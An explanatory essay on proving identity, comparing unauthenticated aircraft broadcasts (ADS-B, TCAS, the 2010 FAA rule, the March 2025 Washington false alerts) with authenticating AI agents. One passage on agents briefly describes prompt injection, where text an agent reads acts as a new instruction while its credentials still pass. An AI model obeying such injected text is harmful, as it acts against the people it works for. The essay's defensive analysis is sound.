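# Authenticating AI agents: what aircraft broadcasts designed without authentication can teach

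## What it means for an aircraft or an AI agent to prove who it is

Authentication means proving that a stated identity is true, or that a message came from the party it names. Most everyday computing depends on it. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the browser checks the bank's certificate before sending the password, and the bank checks the password before showing the account. Aircraft, however, announce their identity and position over open radio in messages that carry no proof of who sent them, and controllers and pilots act on what they receive. AI agents, systems that use AI models to carry out tasks with limited human direction, increasingly deal with strangers' websites and agents on similarly little proof of identity.

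In both settings, a receiver gets a message from a stranger and must decide whether to act on it. The receiver can't refuse every message, because a controller who ignores a real aircraft risks a collision, and a shop that turns away every agent loses business from the honest ones. Aviation has had this problem for longer, and its messages are short enough to examine one bit at a time.

### How air traffic control sees aircraft

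Controllers have three main ways of locating an aircraft, and each asks more of the aircraft than the one before.

Primary radar locates an aircraft without needing a reply from it. A rotating antenna sends out a short radio pulse, and part of the pulse bounces off the aircraft. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. *The 1090 Megahertz Riddle* (Sun, 2021), a guide to decoding aircraft signals, notes that civil primary radar usually gives no height. The echo also doesn't identify the aircraft, so the controller knows only that something is there and roughly where.

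In secondary radar, a ground station transmits an interrogation on 1030 MHz, and the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically, answers on 1090 MHz. Older transponders reply with the aircraft's altitude or with a four-digit code that the controller has given the flight. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, so there are only 4,096 codes. Mode S, which entered service in the 1990s, gives every transponder a 24-bit address, with 16,777,216 possible values, so that a radar can interrogate one aircraft at a time.

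Identity and altitude now come from the aircraft, but the station still measures the distance for itself. Longo, Ratto and colleagues, in *Unknown Target*, give the calculation:

ρ = ½ · c · (ΔT − 3 µs)

Here ρ is the distance, c the speed of light, and ΔT the time between question and answer; the 3 microseconds are the transponder's fixed processing delay. A reply that arrives 1,003 microseconds after the question comes from an aircraft about 150 km away. (TCAS, the cockpit system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, sends the same kind of questions from one aircraft to another.)

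With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its own position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it, without being asked, to anyone in range. "Automatic" means that neither pilot nor controller has to do anything, and "dependent" means that the data depend on the aircraft's own instruments. According to Sun, an airborne aircraft sends its position and velocity twice a second each, and the name of the flight every five seconds.

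ADS-B ground equipment is cheap because it only has to receive. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic, 2013) cites figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, that put the cost of covering a large stretch of airspace at $10–14 million with primary radar, $6 million with Mode S and $380,000 with ADS-B. ADS-B is also more accurate, but the ground no longer makes its own measurement. A controller using primary radar doesn't rely on the aircraft to report anything, while secondary radar relies on it for its name and height, and ADS-B for everything, including its position. Where radar also covers the area, a controller can compare the reported position with the radar's. In thinly populated parts of Australia, according to the same paper, ADS-B was already the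 only means of surveillance by 2013.

### What an ADS-B message contains

An ADS-B message on 1090 MHz is 112 bits long, about as much data as 14 typed characters. Sun decodes a real one:

| Bits | Field | Value in Sun's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Message format | 17, an ADS-B broadcast from a transponder |
| 6–8 | Transponder capability | 5, which also indicates that the aircraft is in the air |
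| 9–32 | 24-bit aircraft address | 4840D6 |
| 33–88 | Content | flight name KLM1023 |
| 89–112 | Parity | 576098 |

A public database links address 4840D6 to a Fokker 70 airliner with the registration PH-KZD. Other messages from the same aircraft carry position or velocity in the 56 content bits, and a receiver combines them into one track because they all have the same address.

According to the FAA's *Section 5. Surveillance Systems*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, the installer programs the address into the transmitter, while an airline crew typically enters the flight name before departure. The name has to match the flight plan, or the controllers' software may fail to connect the aircraft with its plan and the pilot may wait for service. If two aircraft broadcast the same address and the controller has no radar to fall back on, the controller may lose track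 of one or both. The system therefore assumes one address per aircraft, and it relies on good faith and careful data entry to keep that true. Sun points out that owners can have a transponder reprogrammed with another address, and that some military aircraft, and private ones in an FAA privacy programme, do broadcast different addresses.

Only the parity field looks like a safeguard. Before transmission, the equipment treats the first 88 bits as one binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carrying, and appends the 24-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division on all 112 bits. A remainder of zero means the message arrived as sent. Any other remainder means noise or a colliding signal damaged it, and Strohmeier and colleagues report that a receiver can repair up to five wrong bits.

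None of this involves a secret. The divisor is in the published standard, so a false message can carry a correct remainder, much as an invented card number can have a valid check digit. Parity can reveal bits corrupted in transit, but it doesn't identify the sender. Sending false data that a receiver takes for genuine is called spoofing, and the US rule that made ADS-B compulsory, issued in 2010, required no protection against it. Strohmeier and colleagues point out that a sender can also later deny having broadcast something, and no one can prove otherwise, which makes it very hard to hold anybody liable.

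### Identification, authentication, authorization, attestation

People use these words loosely, and much confusion about AI agents comes from mixing them up. The Fokker 70 and an imaginary AI agent that books hotel rooms for a travel company can illustrate each one.

Identification is stating who or what one is. The Fokker's transponder does this with every message that contains 4840D6, and the booking agent does when its request to a hotel's website includes the travel company's name. Neither statement comes with proof, and an impostor could send the same bits.

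The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as a process in which someone proves possession and control of an "authenticator", such as a password or a cryptographic device, that is tied to their account. The guidelines are about people, but the idea also applies to machines. *CABBA* (Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for securing ADS-B, distinguishes entity authentication, which establishes who the sender is, from data origin authentication, which establishes that a given message came from that sender. It also lists integrity, which means that nobody altered the message on the way.

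If the Fokker proves at noon that it holds the secret key for address 4840D6, a message that arrives one second later with the same address could still come from somebody else. *ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, therefore uses one mechanism for the identity and another for the stream of messages, and links the two with a signature. The hotel has an easier job because the booking agent can sign each request separately.

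Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. The Fokker may be the aircraft its address indicates and still lack permission to cross closed airspace. Moskowitz and colleagues write that controllers or an air force currently have to compare the aircraft's transponder code with a flight plan or an approval on file, which is slow and can be dangerous in a crisis. They propose that the air traffic service sign an approval for each flight, which a receiver could check from the broadcast alone. Similarly, even if the hotel is certain which company runs the agent, it still has to determine whether the agent may charge this customer's card, and for how much.

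Attestation is signed evidence about the state of a system, such as which software it is running. ADS-B equipment regularly broadcasts its software standard and how reliable its position data are. At the highest integrity level, Sun explains, the probability that the true position lies outside the stated radius is below one in ten million. These broadcasts describe the state of the system, but they are unsigned, so a receiver has to trust the sender. If the avionics signed a report of their software version with a key that the manufacturer had locked into the hardware, that would be attestation. For the booking agent, attestation would be signed evidence that a particular model, with particular instructions, produced the request.

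### Keys, signatures and certificates

The message authentication code is the oldest of the usual tools for proving a message's origin. Sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching code, and changing even one letter of the message makes the check fail.

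A code made with a shared key works well between two parties who trust each other. Ngamboé and colleagues explain that it fails for a plain broadcast because every receiver needs the key to check the code, and anyone with the key can also make codes. If all the aircraft in Europe shared a key, any of them could impersonate any other, and one careless owner could expose the key for everyone.

A digital signature uses different but mathematically related keys for signing and checking. The sender signs with a private key, which stays secret, and publishes the other key so that anyone can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so thousands of strangers can verify a message that none of them could have forged. Because only the sender holds the private key, a signature is also evidence against a sender who later denies the message. ADS-B provides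 no such evidence.

According to NIST's *Glossary*, a signature does not hide a message's content or protect against replay. Someone can record a genuine signed message and send it again the next day, and it will still pass the check unless it contains a time or serial number that the receiver looks at. A signature proves control of a key, so a thief who has copied the key can also produce valid signatures.

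A public key is only a long number, and an impostor can publish one under any name. To show whose key it is, a certificate authority signs a certificate, a short document stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. In Moskowitz and colleagues' scheme, the certificate links the aircraft's 24-bit address to its key, within a system that each state manages for its own aircraft.

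The receiver then has to know the authority's key, which may itself come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on. This chain of trust ends at a trust anchor, a key that the receiver accepts without a certificate because someone built it into the equipment or delivered it by a safe route. A browser contains a set of anchors chosen by its maker. An aircraft receiver would need anchors for every country whose aircraft it might meet, and a way to learn that an authority has withdrawn a certificate. Running the authorities and getting everyone else to accept them is harder than the mathematics.

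### Why an AI agent is harder to pin down

NIST (2026) describes AI agents as software systems that use data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously. In current agents, an AI model receives a goal and chooses actions such as calling a tool, opening a website or writing to another agent, using the result of each action to pick the next.

Inside a single company, an administrator knows every agent, gives each a credential and blocks everything else. In an open multi-agent environment, agents from different owners meet without prior arrangement, and no single operator controls who joins. The hotel's website is in this position once booking agents start arriving from firms the hotel doesn't know. The 1090 MHz band is similarly open, since anyone can physically transmit on it, but states register aircraft and allot addresses, so a controller can at least look up an address in a list.

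With agents it is not even obvious what the list should contain. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that the identity of an agent can mean:

- the model, that is, the trained weights
- the agent proper, which is the model together with its instructions, tools and credentials
- the workload, one running copy on one machine
- the delegated identity, meaning the authority that a person or organisation has handed over

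A hotel learns very little from the name of the model, because thousands of unrelated companies may use the same one. It mostly cares about the delegated identity, meaning who pays and who answers for mistakes. An investigator tracing a fraudulent booking would want to know which workload made it.

The plainest difference between an AI agent and an aircraft or a person is that one agent configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying each copy to a piece of hardware. Running a thousand copies of an agent under one name is ordinary practice, whereas two aircraft with the same address are a fault that somebody has to fix.

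A company may also start a copy of an agent for a single booking and delete it a minute later, and many agents by default keep no memory between sessions. A record of good behaviour can then be tied only to the owner or the configuration.

Agents also create other agents. The booking agent may start one sub-agent to compare prices and another to pay, and the hotel then hears from a program that no human set up directly. Otsuka and colleagues state that each handover may narrow the permitted actions but must never widen them. Checking this requires the whole chain of handovers back to the customer, and they found no deployed standard for verifying chains of more than one step.

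Finally, an agent can change while its name and key stay the same. Its owner can swap the model or rewrite the instructions overnight. Outsiders can sometimes interfere too, through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads while working acts as a new instruction. A credential issued before such a change still passes every check afterward.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems built for humans cannot be extended to agents, and that new ones must be designed from first principles. NIST, in a blog post drawing on public comments about agent identity, says that many of the difficulties are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Current practice seems to support NIST. By Otsuka and colleagues' own figures, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% treat an agent as a party with its own identity. Sharing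 keys is an old mistake with a known remedy. A service that receives the same key from fifty agents cannot tell them apart, and blocking the key to stop one agent stops them all.

The stronger argument that AI agents are something new concerns their behaviour. Companies routinely copy and update web servers without confusing anyone about who they are dealing with, because the copies answer the same request in much the same way and the owner decides when the code changes. An AI model can respond differently to identical input, and its instructions can change in the middle of a task. Even with flawless proof of which agent is calling, the hotel therefore learns less about how the caller will behave than it would from the same proof for a server.

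## The 2010 rule that required aircraft to broadcast without authentication

The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements To Support Air Traffic Control* (2010), published on 28 May, made ADS-B compulsory in the United States and gave owners until 1 January 2020 to fit the equipment. The requirement covers aircraft flying at 18,000 feet or higher, near the busiest airports, and in most airspace above 10,000 feet. At 18,000 feet and above, aircraft have to broadcast on 1090 MHz, the international frequency. Lower down they may instead use the Universal Access Transceiver (UAT), a link on 978 MHz that suits private aircraft. The rule only requires aircraft to send broadcasts ("ADS-B Out"). Receiving other aircraft's broadcasts in the cockpit ("ADS-B In") stayed voluntary because its standards were still immature.

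The rule sets strict limits on accidental errors. The reported position must be accurate to within 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 metres) and no more than two seconds old when it is sent. The chance that a fault makes the equipment send false or misleading data must not exceed one in 100,000 per hour. The rule has no technical requirement to guard against a sender who sets out to deceive, and the FAA gave its reasons in Section V, "Security", which takes up less than one of the rule's 36 pages.

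### What the Defense Department and others objected

The FAA had published a draft of the rule in October 2007 and asked for comments. The ADS-B Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2008), a panel the agency had set up to advise on it, reviewed submissions from 165 organisations and individuals. Seventeen of them, including the Defense Department, two airlines and an avionics manufacturer, warned about malicious use.

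The Defense Department worried mainly that ADS-B would let anyone with a receiver learn where a military aircraft was and where it was heading, without a radar. Other commenters feared that terrorists would use the broadcasts to find airliners, that jamming would block the signals, or that someone would send controllers signals for aircraft that did not exist. Several wanted encryption. Some complained that RTCA, the US body that writes the technical standards for ADS-B, had rejected security features a few months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Defense Department asked the FAA to work with it and the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risks.

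One individual asked what would happen if the FAA deployed ADS-B without a secure link and later decided it needed one, and who would pay to modify or replace thousands of systems. Neither the committee nor the FAA answered him in Section V.

The ADS-B Aviation Rulemaking Committee agreed that spoofing was possible, but thought that checking the reports against radar and other independent surveillance would be enough to defeat it. On tracking, the committee pointed out that existing transponders already let a determined person find and identify an aircraft.

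### The FAA's reply

The FAA replied in part that its ADS-B ground system had passed federal security certifications in 2008 and 2009, and that the agency would test the system every year. These checks protect data once it reaches the FAA, but they can't establish that a message came from the aircraft named in it.

The agency had also studied whether someone could use the broadcasts to target an airliner. It concluded that ADS-B data added no risk beyond what aircraft already faced. Reviewers, including the Defense Department, the FBI and the Secret Service, found no reason to reject the analysis. The agency kept the study confidential and reported only its conclusion, so outsiders could not check the analysis or the reviews.

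The FAA argued that ADS-B would be no more open to spoofing or jamming than the transponder replies that secondary radar already used, and that both were very rare. It added that software would combine ADS-B with primary and secondary radar on controllers' displays, giving most weight to the most accurate measurement. If a message placed an airliner 40 km north of an airport and two radars covering that spot found nothing there, the software would reveal the discrepancy.

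The comparison with transponders was partly fair. Mode S replies carry no proof of origin either, but the radar measures the aircraft's position itself, while ADS-B relies on the position in the broadcast. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), a study that surveyed pilots and controllers, lists the same attacks for both systems but notes that making an aircraft vanish is much easier with ADS-B than with Mode S radar.

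The argument from the rarity of attacks did not hold up well. By 2013, Strohmeier and colleagues were reporting that earlier estimates of how hard an attack would be were out of date because of cheap programmable radios. The FAA's record of the past was sound, but few past attacks are weak evidence about the future when the price of the equipment is falling.

### Encryption is not authentication

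The FAA's last technical argument, that encrypting any ADS-B data "would unnecessarily limit its use internationally", was correct but addressed only half of the problem.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message, and can leave it readable by everyone, as a signature does. Encryption would address the Defense Department's worry about being watched, but detecting phantom aircraft requires authentication.

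ADS-B works only if aircraft and controllers from any country can read it. American controllers and any nearby aircraft must be able to read the broadcasts of a Brazilian airliner over Texas, so if the broadcasts were encrypted, every country would need the keys. Strohmeier and colleagues, discussing secret codes for civil aviation generally, doubted that they would stay secret for long. Industry opinion had been similar for some time. AIN's *ADS-B Is Insecure and Easily Spoofed, Say Hackers* (2012), an aviation news article, quotes an older assessment whose writer saw no effective way to encrypt ADS-B without undermining the whole concept. The same writer thought that some uses would need independent checks of the data, partly to detect spoofing.

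Section V does not discuss authentication. The commenters are partly to blame, because they had asked for encryption to prevent both eavesdropping and disruption. A worldwide secret key would have stopped outsiders from forging broadcasts for as long as it stayed secret, but signatures would have done so without a shared key.

The FAA's objection would have applied only in part to signatures. Foreign receivers could have read signed messages even with no means of checking the signatures, but governments would still have had to agree on whose certificates to accept. The FAA could also have cited physical limits, but it didn't. Strohmeier and colleagues note that a message usually has no content bits to spare, and the 1090 MHz frequency was so crowded that the committee's first recommendation was an urgent study of congestion. Together, these problems made a respectable case against requiring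 authentication in 2010, and later proposals for adding it have all had to deal with them.

### What the equipment cost

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $3.3 billion to $7.0 billion in total, most of it paid by aircraft owners. *FAA Faces Significant Risks in Implementing the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Program* (2010), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, gives the FAA's estimates for a single aircraft.

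| Cost of ADS-B Out, as estimated in 2010 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rule | $3.3 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Industry's share of that total | $2.5 billion | $6.2 billion |
| One airliner, 1090 MHz | $32,000 | $174,640 |
| One private aircraft, 978 MHz | $7,644 | $10,920 |

These figures are forecasts of the cost of fitting ADS-B and do not include the cost of securing it. They generally leave out the cost of taking airliners out of service for the work, and the FAA expected some prices to fall as demand grew. The auditors put the cost of the government's ADS-B programme at about $4.0 billion through 2035, but called that figure uncertain. It should not be added to the rule's total, because the FAA measured the rule against the cost of continuing with radar.

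Even without security requirements, it was unclear whether the rule's benefits would exceed its costs. At a 3% annual discount rate, the FAA's estimates ranged from a net benefit of $2.29 billion to a net loss of $1.49 billion. Private owners fared worst, since the FAA had put their costs at $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion in the draft rule and their benefits at no more than $200 million. The FAA would have had to weigh any further requirement, such as authentication, against these estimates.

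### Equipment that was already flying

Some airlines had installed ADS-B before they were required to. About 7,500 aircraft in the United States were already sending some data under an earlier standard, and several commenters wanted the FAA to let them use it before 2020.

The FAA found that only about 1,500 of these aircraft sent enough information to help keep aircraft five nautical miles apart over the Gulf of Mexico, or to be useful to the software that helps controllers foresee conflicts. The older units did not report accuracy and integrity separately, and during an outage they could fill the integrity field with accuracy data, so a receiver might trust a position it should have rejected. They also left out the four-digit code that controllers' computers needed. Most had been installed under an approval that showed only that they did no harm to the aircraft.

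The FAA then compared the costs and benefits of a stopgap. In the Gulf, it would have recovered about 70% of its cost. For the controllers' software, the benefits were $72 million and the costs $31 million, but the FAA still rejected it. The nationwide ground network would not be ready until 2013, which left about seven years of use. Many owners would have had to spend an estimated $15,000 per aircraft on an interim upgrade and then pay again to meet the 2020 standard.

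The number of equipped aircraft was a poor measure of what the equipment could support, because four in five of those 7,500 aircraft were not broadcasting enough to be useful for these purposes. The FAA could set them aside because controllers did not yet depend on them, but that would change in 2020, when the same format became the working basis of air traffic control. The years before that deadline were the cheapest time to add authentication, since owners had to buy or upgrade equipment anyway. No finished design existed, and the FAA did not ask for one. The man who asked who would pay for thousands of replacements had seen the difficulty two years before the final rule.

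### A fixed address that anyone can follow

Most of the privacy objections came from pilots with no connection to national security. An aircraft's 24-bit address stays the same from flight to flight, and anyone can look it up in the public US register. Private pilots feared that the FAA would use the data to fine them or charge them fees. The TailLight Consortium, which advocated for business aviation, worried that outsiders would track company jets and guess at mergers.

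The ADS-B Aviation Rulemaking Committee wanted to keep privacy at about its existing level. It asked the FAA to let aircraft on either frequency use an anonymous address when they fly by sight and don't need controllers. It also wanted addresses that did not easily reveal the registration painted on the tail, and legal protection for the list that links the two.

The FAA replied that nobody has a right to privacy when flying in the national airspace. It kept UAT equipment's existing anonymity feature, which picks a random temporary address. A pilot may use the feature only when flying by sight, with no flight plan and no request for air traffic services. A pilot who uses it gives up the better search and rescue that ADS-B offers. Equipment on 1090 MHz had no such feature, and the rule did not add one. The FAA also did not change how it assigns addresses, and it reserved the right to ban anonymity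 later.

The Plane & Pilot article *No Ghosts in the Air* plays down the danger of fake aircraft but accepts privacy as a legitimate concern. Websites show the identity and live position of aircraft without the safeguards that exist for radar data.

The random address is enough for basic air traffic control, because controllers can follow an aircraft and steer others around it without knowing who owns it. They already did this with older transponders set to the shared code 1200. A fixed address without proof serves honest owners badly, because it makes them easy to track while receivers still can't be sure the address is genuine. A signature would help receivers check the address but wouldn't protect the owner's privacy.

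### The warnings from 2012 on

All of this was publicly known when the FAA wrote the rule. Strohmeier and colleagues trace online warnings back to 1999 and say the official ADS-B standards did not mention security.

The subject reached the newspapers in July 2012. Costin and Francillon (2012) demonstrated several attacks in *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. These included listening in, jamming, replaying old messages and injecting new ones. They concluded that such attacks were easy and practical for a moderately sophisticated attacker.

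The FAA stood by its reasoning, calling the system secure and saying that it would filter fake targets from controllers' displays, according to AIN's *Hackers, FAA Disagree Over ADS-B Vulnerability* (2012). ITT Exelis, the main contractor, said the system had several independent ways to check that an aircraft is where it reports to be. Officials added in NPR's *Could the New Air Traffic Control System Be Hacked?* (2012) that they had never recorded a ghost aircraft over the United States. NATS, Britain's main air traffic provider, acknowledged in *Is air traffic control a soft target for hackers?* (2013) that someone could broadcast a fake aircraft, but said it never relied on a single source for an aircraft's position.

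These claims are compatible. The researchers had shown that an ADS-B receiver by itself will accept a well-formed false message, while the FAA was describing a network that compares the message with radar data before it reaches a controller. The FAA had no such answer for receivers without radar data, such as a tracking website (one of which later displayed a fake presidential aircraft) or the display in another cockpit.

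Official interest grew slowly. Brad Haines, one of the hackers in the news that summer, told AIN that no authority had contacted him for advice. ICAO put security on the agenda of its next air navigation conference and set up a task force. By then the equipment was spreading fast. Strohmeier and colleagues cite reports that 70 to 80 percent of the world's commercial aircraft had ADS-B transponders by 2013. Three years later, fewer than 20 percent of the pilots and controllers surveyed for *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* knew of ADS-B's shortcomings, so most didn't know they needed the scepticism that might have caught a false signal.

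### The auditors' finding in 2018

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, revisited the Defense Department's objections ten years after the department made them. GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2018), the public version of a classified report, found that the Defense Department and the FAA had been identifying risks since 2008 but had not approved a solution to any of them. The two agencies had concentrated on equipping military aircraft with ADS-B, and their draft agreement covered installation, costs and responsibilities but not the security risks.

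Tracking was the best-documented risk, and the auditors themselves followed various military aircraft using public information. According to an earlier study for the Air Force, the exact position of an F-22 stealth fighter is classified as secret, but ADS-B would broadcast it to everyone.

Before ADS-B, the public got its flight data from the FAA, which removed military flights first. FAA officials told GAO that this filtering worked until about 2012, when networks of hobbyists' receivers began to calculate the positions of aircraft with Mode S transponders. Aircraft with ADS-B broadcast their own positions, which the FAA can't filter. The FAA's claim that ADS-B added no risk is plausible for an airliner on a published timetable, but it was doubtful even in 2010 for a military aircraft on a sensitive mission.

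FAA officials told GAO that they guard against spoofing by checking ADS-B against radar, the same answer the FAA gave in 2010. Both agencies had identified another possible fix, but as of November 2017 they had neither tested it nor scheduled a test.

The Defense Department and the FAA signed an agreement in August 2018, and in 2019 the FAA allowed certain military aircraft to fly without broadcasting. GAO then closed its recommendations as implemented, noting that the Defense Department had also reported further work on cyber-attack and electronic warfare. The main remedy, letting the aircraft most at risk from tracking stop broadcasting, left all other aircraft's broadcasts as easy to imitate as before. Controllers also need radar to follow an aircraft that doesn't broadcast.

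### How much depended on keeping radar

The FAA's argument that it could counter spoofing rested almost entirely on fusion. This was a reasonable plan, but fusion was unfinished when the rule came out in 2010, and controllers could not yet rely on it. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported that October that most controllers' systems could not yet process and display ADS-B. At Louisville, Kentucky, an early test site, aircraft on the screen split in two or drifted and set off false alerts, and controllers often chose to limit their use of ADS-B. The auditors regarded fusion as an important step towards fixing these faults.

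The security argument also depended on the FAA keeping its radars, and the FAA had decided how many to keep for a different reason. Its study of backups, completed in January 2007, examined what controllers would do if satellite navigation failed. On that basis, the FAA decided to keep all 150 of the secondary radars that cover traffic between airports and about 40, or roughly half, of those in the busiest areas around airports. It also planned to keep all its primary radars, to cope with aircraft whose equipment broke down. If a better backup for satellite navigation became available, the FAA would lose its reason for keeping the secondary radars, and removing them would also remove part of the protection against spoofing.

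The ADS-B Aviation Rulemaking Committee's report relied on radar to defeat spoofing, but it also urged the FAA to look for a backup that would let it remove secondary radar altogether. The FAA was more cautious, and told GAO in 2017 that it would keep every primary radar, every high-altitude secondary radar, and the low-altitude ones around at least 30 major airports. Radar would therefore remain available to counter spoofing in the busiest airspace. Military commanders were still uneasy, because they had not seen an updated plan for retiring radars since 2012.

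ADS-B brings the greatest benefit where there is no radar, because it lets aircraft fly closer together. Without radar, controllers had kept some routes as much as 90 nautical miles apart, and ADS-B could bring those routes within 20 nautical miles of each other. Over the Gulf of Mexico, the FAA and the industry expected the distance between aircraft to shrink from 50 nautical miles to 5. But controllers in these places rely on ADS-B messages with little to check them against.

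Radar is also a better check on position than on identity, because even secondary radar gets an aircraft's identification from its own transponder. If an aircraft reports its true position but gives another aircraft's address, the radar and broadcast positions agree and fusion reveals no discrepancy.

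## The false collision alerts at Washington National Airport in March 2025

On the morning of 1 March 2025, the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) in one airliner after another warned of an aircraft near Washington that nobody could find. Controllers can compare an aircraft's broadcast with radar before they act on it. Pilots who get a TCAS warning can't wait for that check, because the system's designers made it independent of the ground so that it would still work after a controller's mistake.

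### What TCAS does and why pilots must obey it

TCAS locates nearby aircraft from their transponders' replies. It times the replies to get the distance, as secondary radar does, and uses a fixed set of antennas to estimate the direction, with errors of up to 27 degrees.

Pilots can get two levels of collision warning. The journalist Wise (2025) explains in *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* that they hear "Traffic, traffic" when a collision could be 20 to 48 seconds away. This is a traffic advisory, which means only that they should look for the other aircraft. At 15 to 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, a command such as "Climb" or "Descend". Some Airbus aircraft follow the command automatically.

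Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. When two aircraft with TCAS converge, their units coordinate by radio so that one climbs and the other descends. A pilot who obeys the controller instead may therefore fly into the other aircraft's path. Pilots may refuse only if the aircraft can't perform the manoeuvre or the manoeuvre would endanger someone.

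According to Wise, no US airliner had been in a midair collision from the early 1990s, when TCAS entered service, until 29 January 2025. That evening an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. TCAS had given the jet's crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds earlier, but it is designed to stop giving spoken alerts below 900 feet to avoid distracting pilots during landing.

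The messages TCAS relies on are not authenticated, so it treats a well-formed reply as coming from a real aircraft. Controllers cannot cancel the command that follows, even when their own radar shows no other aircraft nearby. Following a false command can itself be dangerous. Longo and colleagues cite cases in which abrupt avoidance manoeuvres injured passengers and crew.

### Three hours on a Saturday morning

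The alerts began shortly before 6:10 a.m. local time and ended shortly after 9:10. They came as aircraft descended towards the airport from the north, along the Potomac River, on a route that bends around the closed airspace over the White House and the vice president's residence. Several crews were at about 1,200 feet when they received TCAS instructions to descend away from an aircraft displayed above them. The pilots looked but saw no aircraft there, although visibility was at least three miles. Controllers in the tower told them they knew of no traffic there.

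Most crews landed after concluding that the sky was clear of traffic, but three broke off their approaches. The Independent reported that the FAA acknowledged the alerts on the Monday and said it was investigating.

The morning is unusually well documented because aircraft broadcast a short report whenever TCAS issues a command, a feature engineers added to help controllers. If the intruder has only an older transponder, the report includes its height, distance and direction. Hobbyists' receivers pick up these reports along with ordinary ADS-B messages. Longo and colleagues collected 110 of the reports from 1 March and compared them with radio recordings.

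All 110 described the intruder as an aircraft with an old-style transponder, which reports a height but no address. Of these, 106 gave the height as 2,300 feet and four gave it as 2,500 feet. Because those four all came from one aircraft, Longo and colleagues attributed them to transmission errors, which the old format cannot detect because it has no parity field. The median reported distance was only 370 metres, and the direction was usually a little to the left of the nose.

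### Why the counts differ

Longo and colleagues list ten aircraft. Eight crews reported commands over the radio, and the 110 messages came from those eight aircraft. The other two crews reported only traffic advisories.

Other accounts give different totals. A U.S. House of Representatives (2025) letter to the secretaries of transportation and homeland security mentions ten commands and three aborted landings. *Navy, Secret Service counter-drone technology testing led to faulty cockpit alerts*, a March 2025 Reuters report, gives the number of affected flights as a dozen or more.

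Much of the gap exists because the sources' counts cover different things. One aircraft can receive several commands, and some crews may have had an alert without mentioning it on the radio. The letter covers the whole first week of March, and Wise reports a second batch of alerts five days after the first. The letter also includes Coast Guard aircraft, whereas all ten flights on Longo and colleagues' list were airline flights. Nobody has published a full list that would reconcile the counts.

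### What could have produced the intruder

Faulty equipment is the easiest explanation to dismiss. The affected airliners came from two manufacturers and were built between 2004 and 2021, so it is unlikely that they all developed the same fault on one morning. TCAS sometimes mistakes a reflection of its own aircraft's signal for another aircraft, but Hoag and Sirigu of Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, point out in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained* that the intruder's height stayed the same whatever the height of the approaching airliner, which rules out that error. They also found that the area normally sees fewer than three TCAS commands a month.

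A real aircraft fits the messages better but would have had to behave very oddly. The distances reported from different points on the approach don't lead back to a single place, so the intruder wasn't hovering. It would have had to keep pace with each airliner in turn, a few hundred metres away, and stay level throughout, without any pilot seeing it or any controller noticing it on radar. Longo and colleagues considered a fast drone but thought it improbable, partly because drones don't normally carry this kind of equipment.

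The remaining explanation is that the signals came from a transmitter on the ground, not from a real aircraft. Hoag and Sirigu wrote that the data couldn't settle whether the source was in the air or on the ground, but they had only the tracking data and not the pilots' reports that the sky was empty.

### The Secret Service and the Navy

The first public explanation came on 27 March, at a Senate hearing about the January collision. Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone technology in the band that TCAS uses, despite an earlier FAA warning. When Cruz asked Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the FAA, whether this was correct, Rocheleau said it was, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*.

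The Secret Service told Reuters the same day that it had not tested any drone systems in the Washington area on 1 March. A Navy official later told Wise, "We weren't involved."

The House letter, dated 14 April, has the most detail. Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on the transportation and homeland security committees, signed it and relied on a briefing by FAA staff on 31 March. According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a set range of frequencies, with filters to prevent interference with neighbouring ones. It concluded that the Secret Service had gone outside those limits. The FAA had also not been told that the equipment was on. Larsen and Thompson wrote that the Department of Homeland Security had opened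 an internal investigation.

A government source told Wise that the site was the Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives. If so, the Navy may have been involved only as the owner of the land, which would explain both Cruz's version and the Navy's denial. The Secret Service then told Wise that it was still reviewing the event to make sure its systems did not interfere with commercial flights. Wise took this as confirmation, though the spokesman admitted nothing outright. The FAA told him that it had found and corrected the source and that there had been no further trouble.

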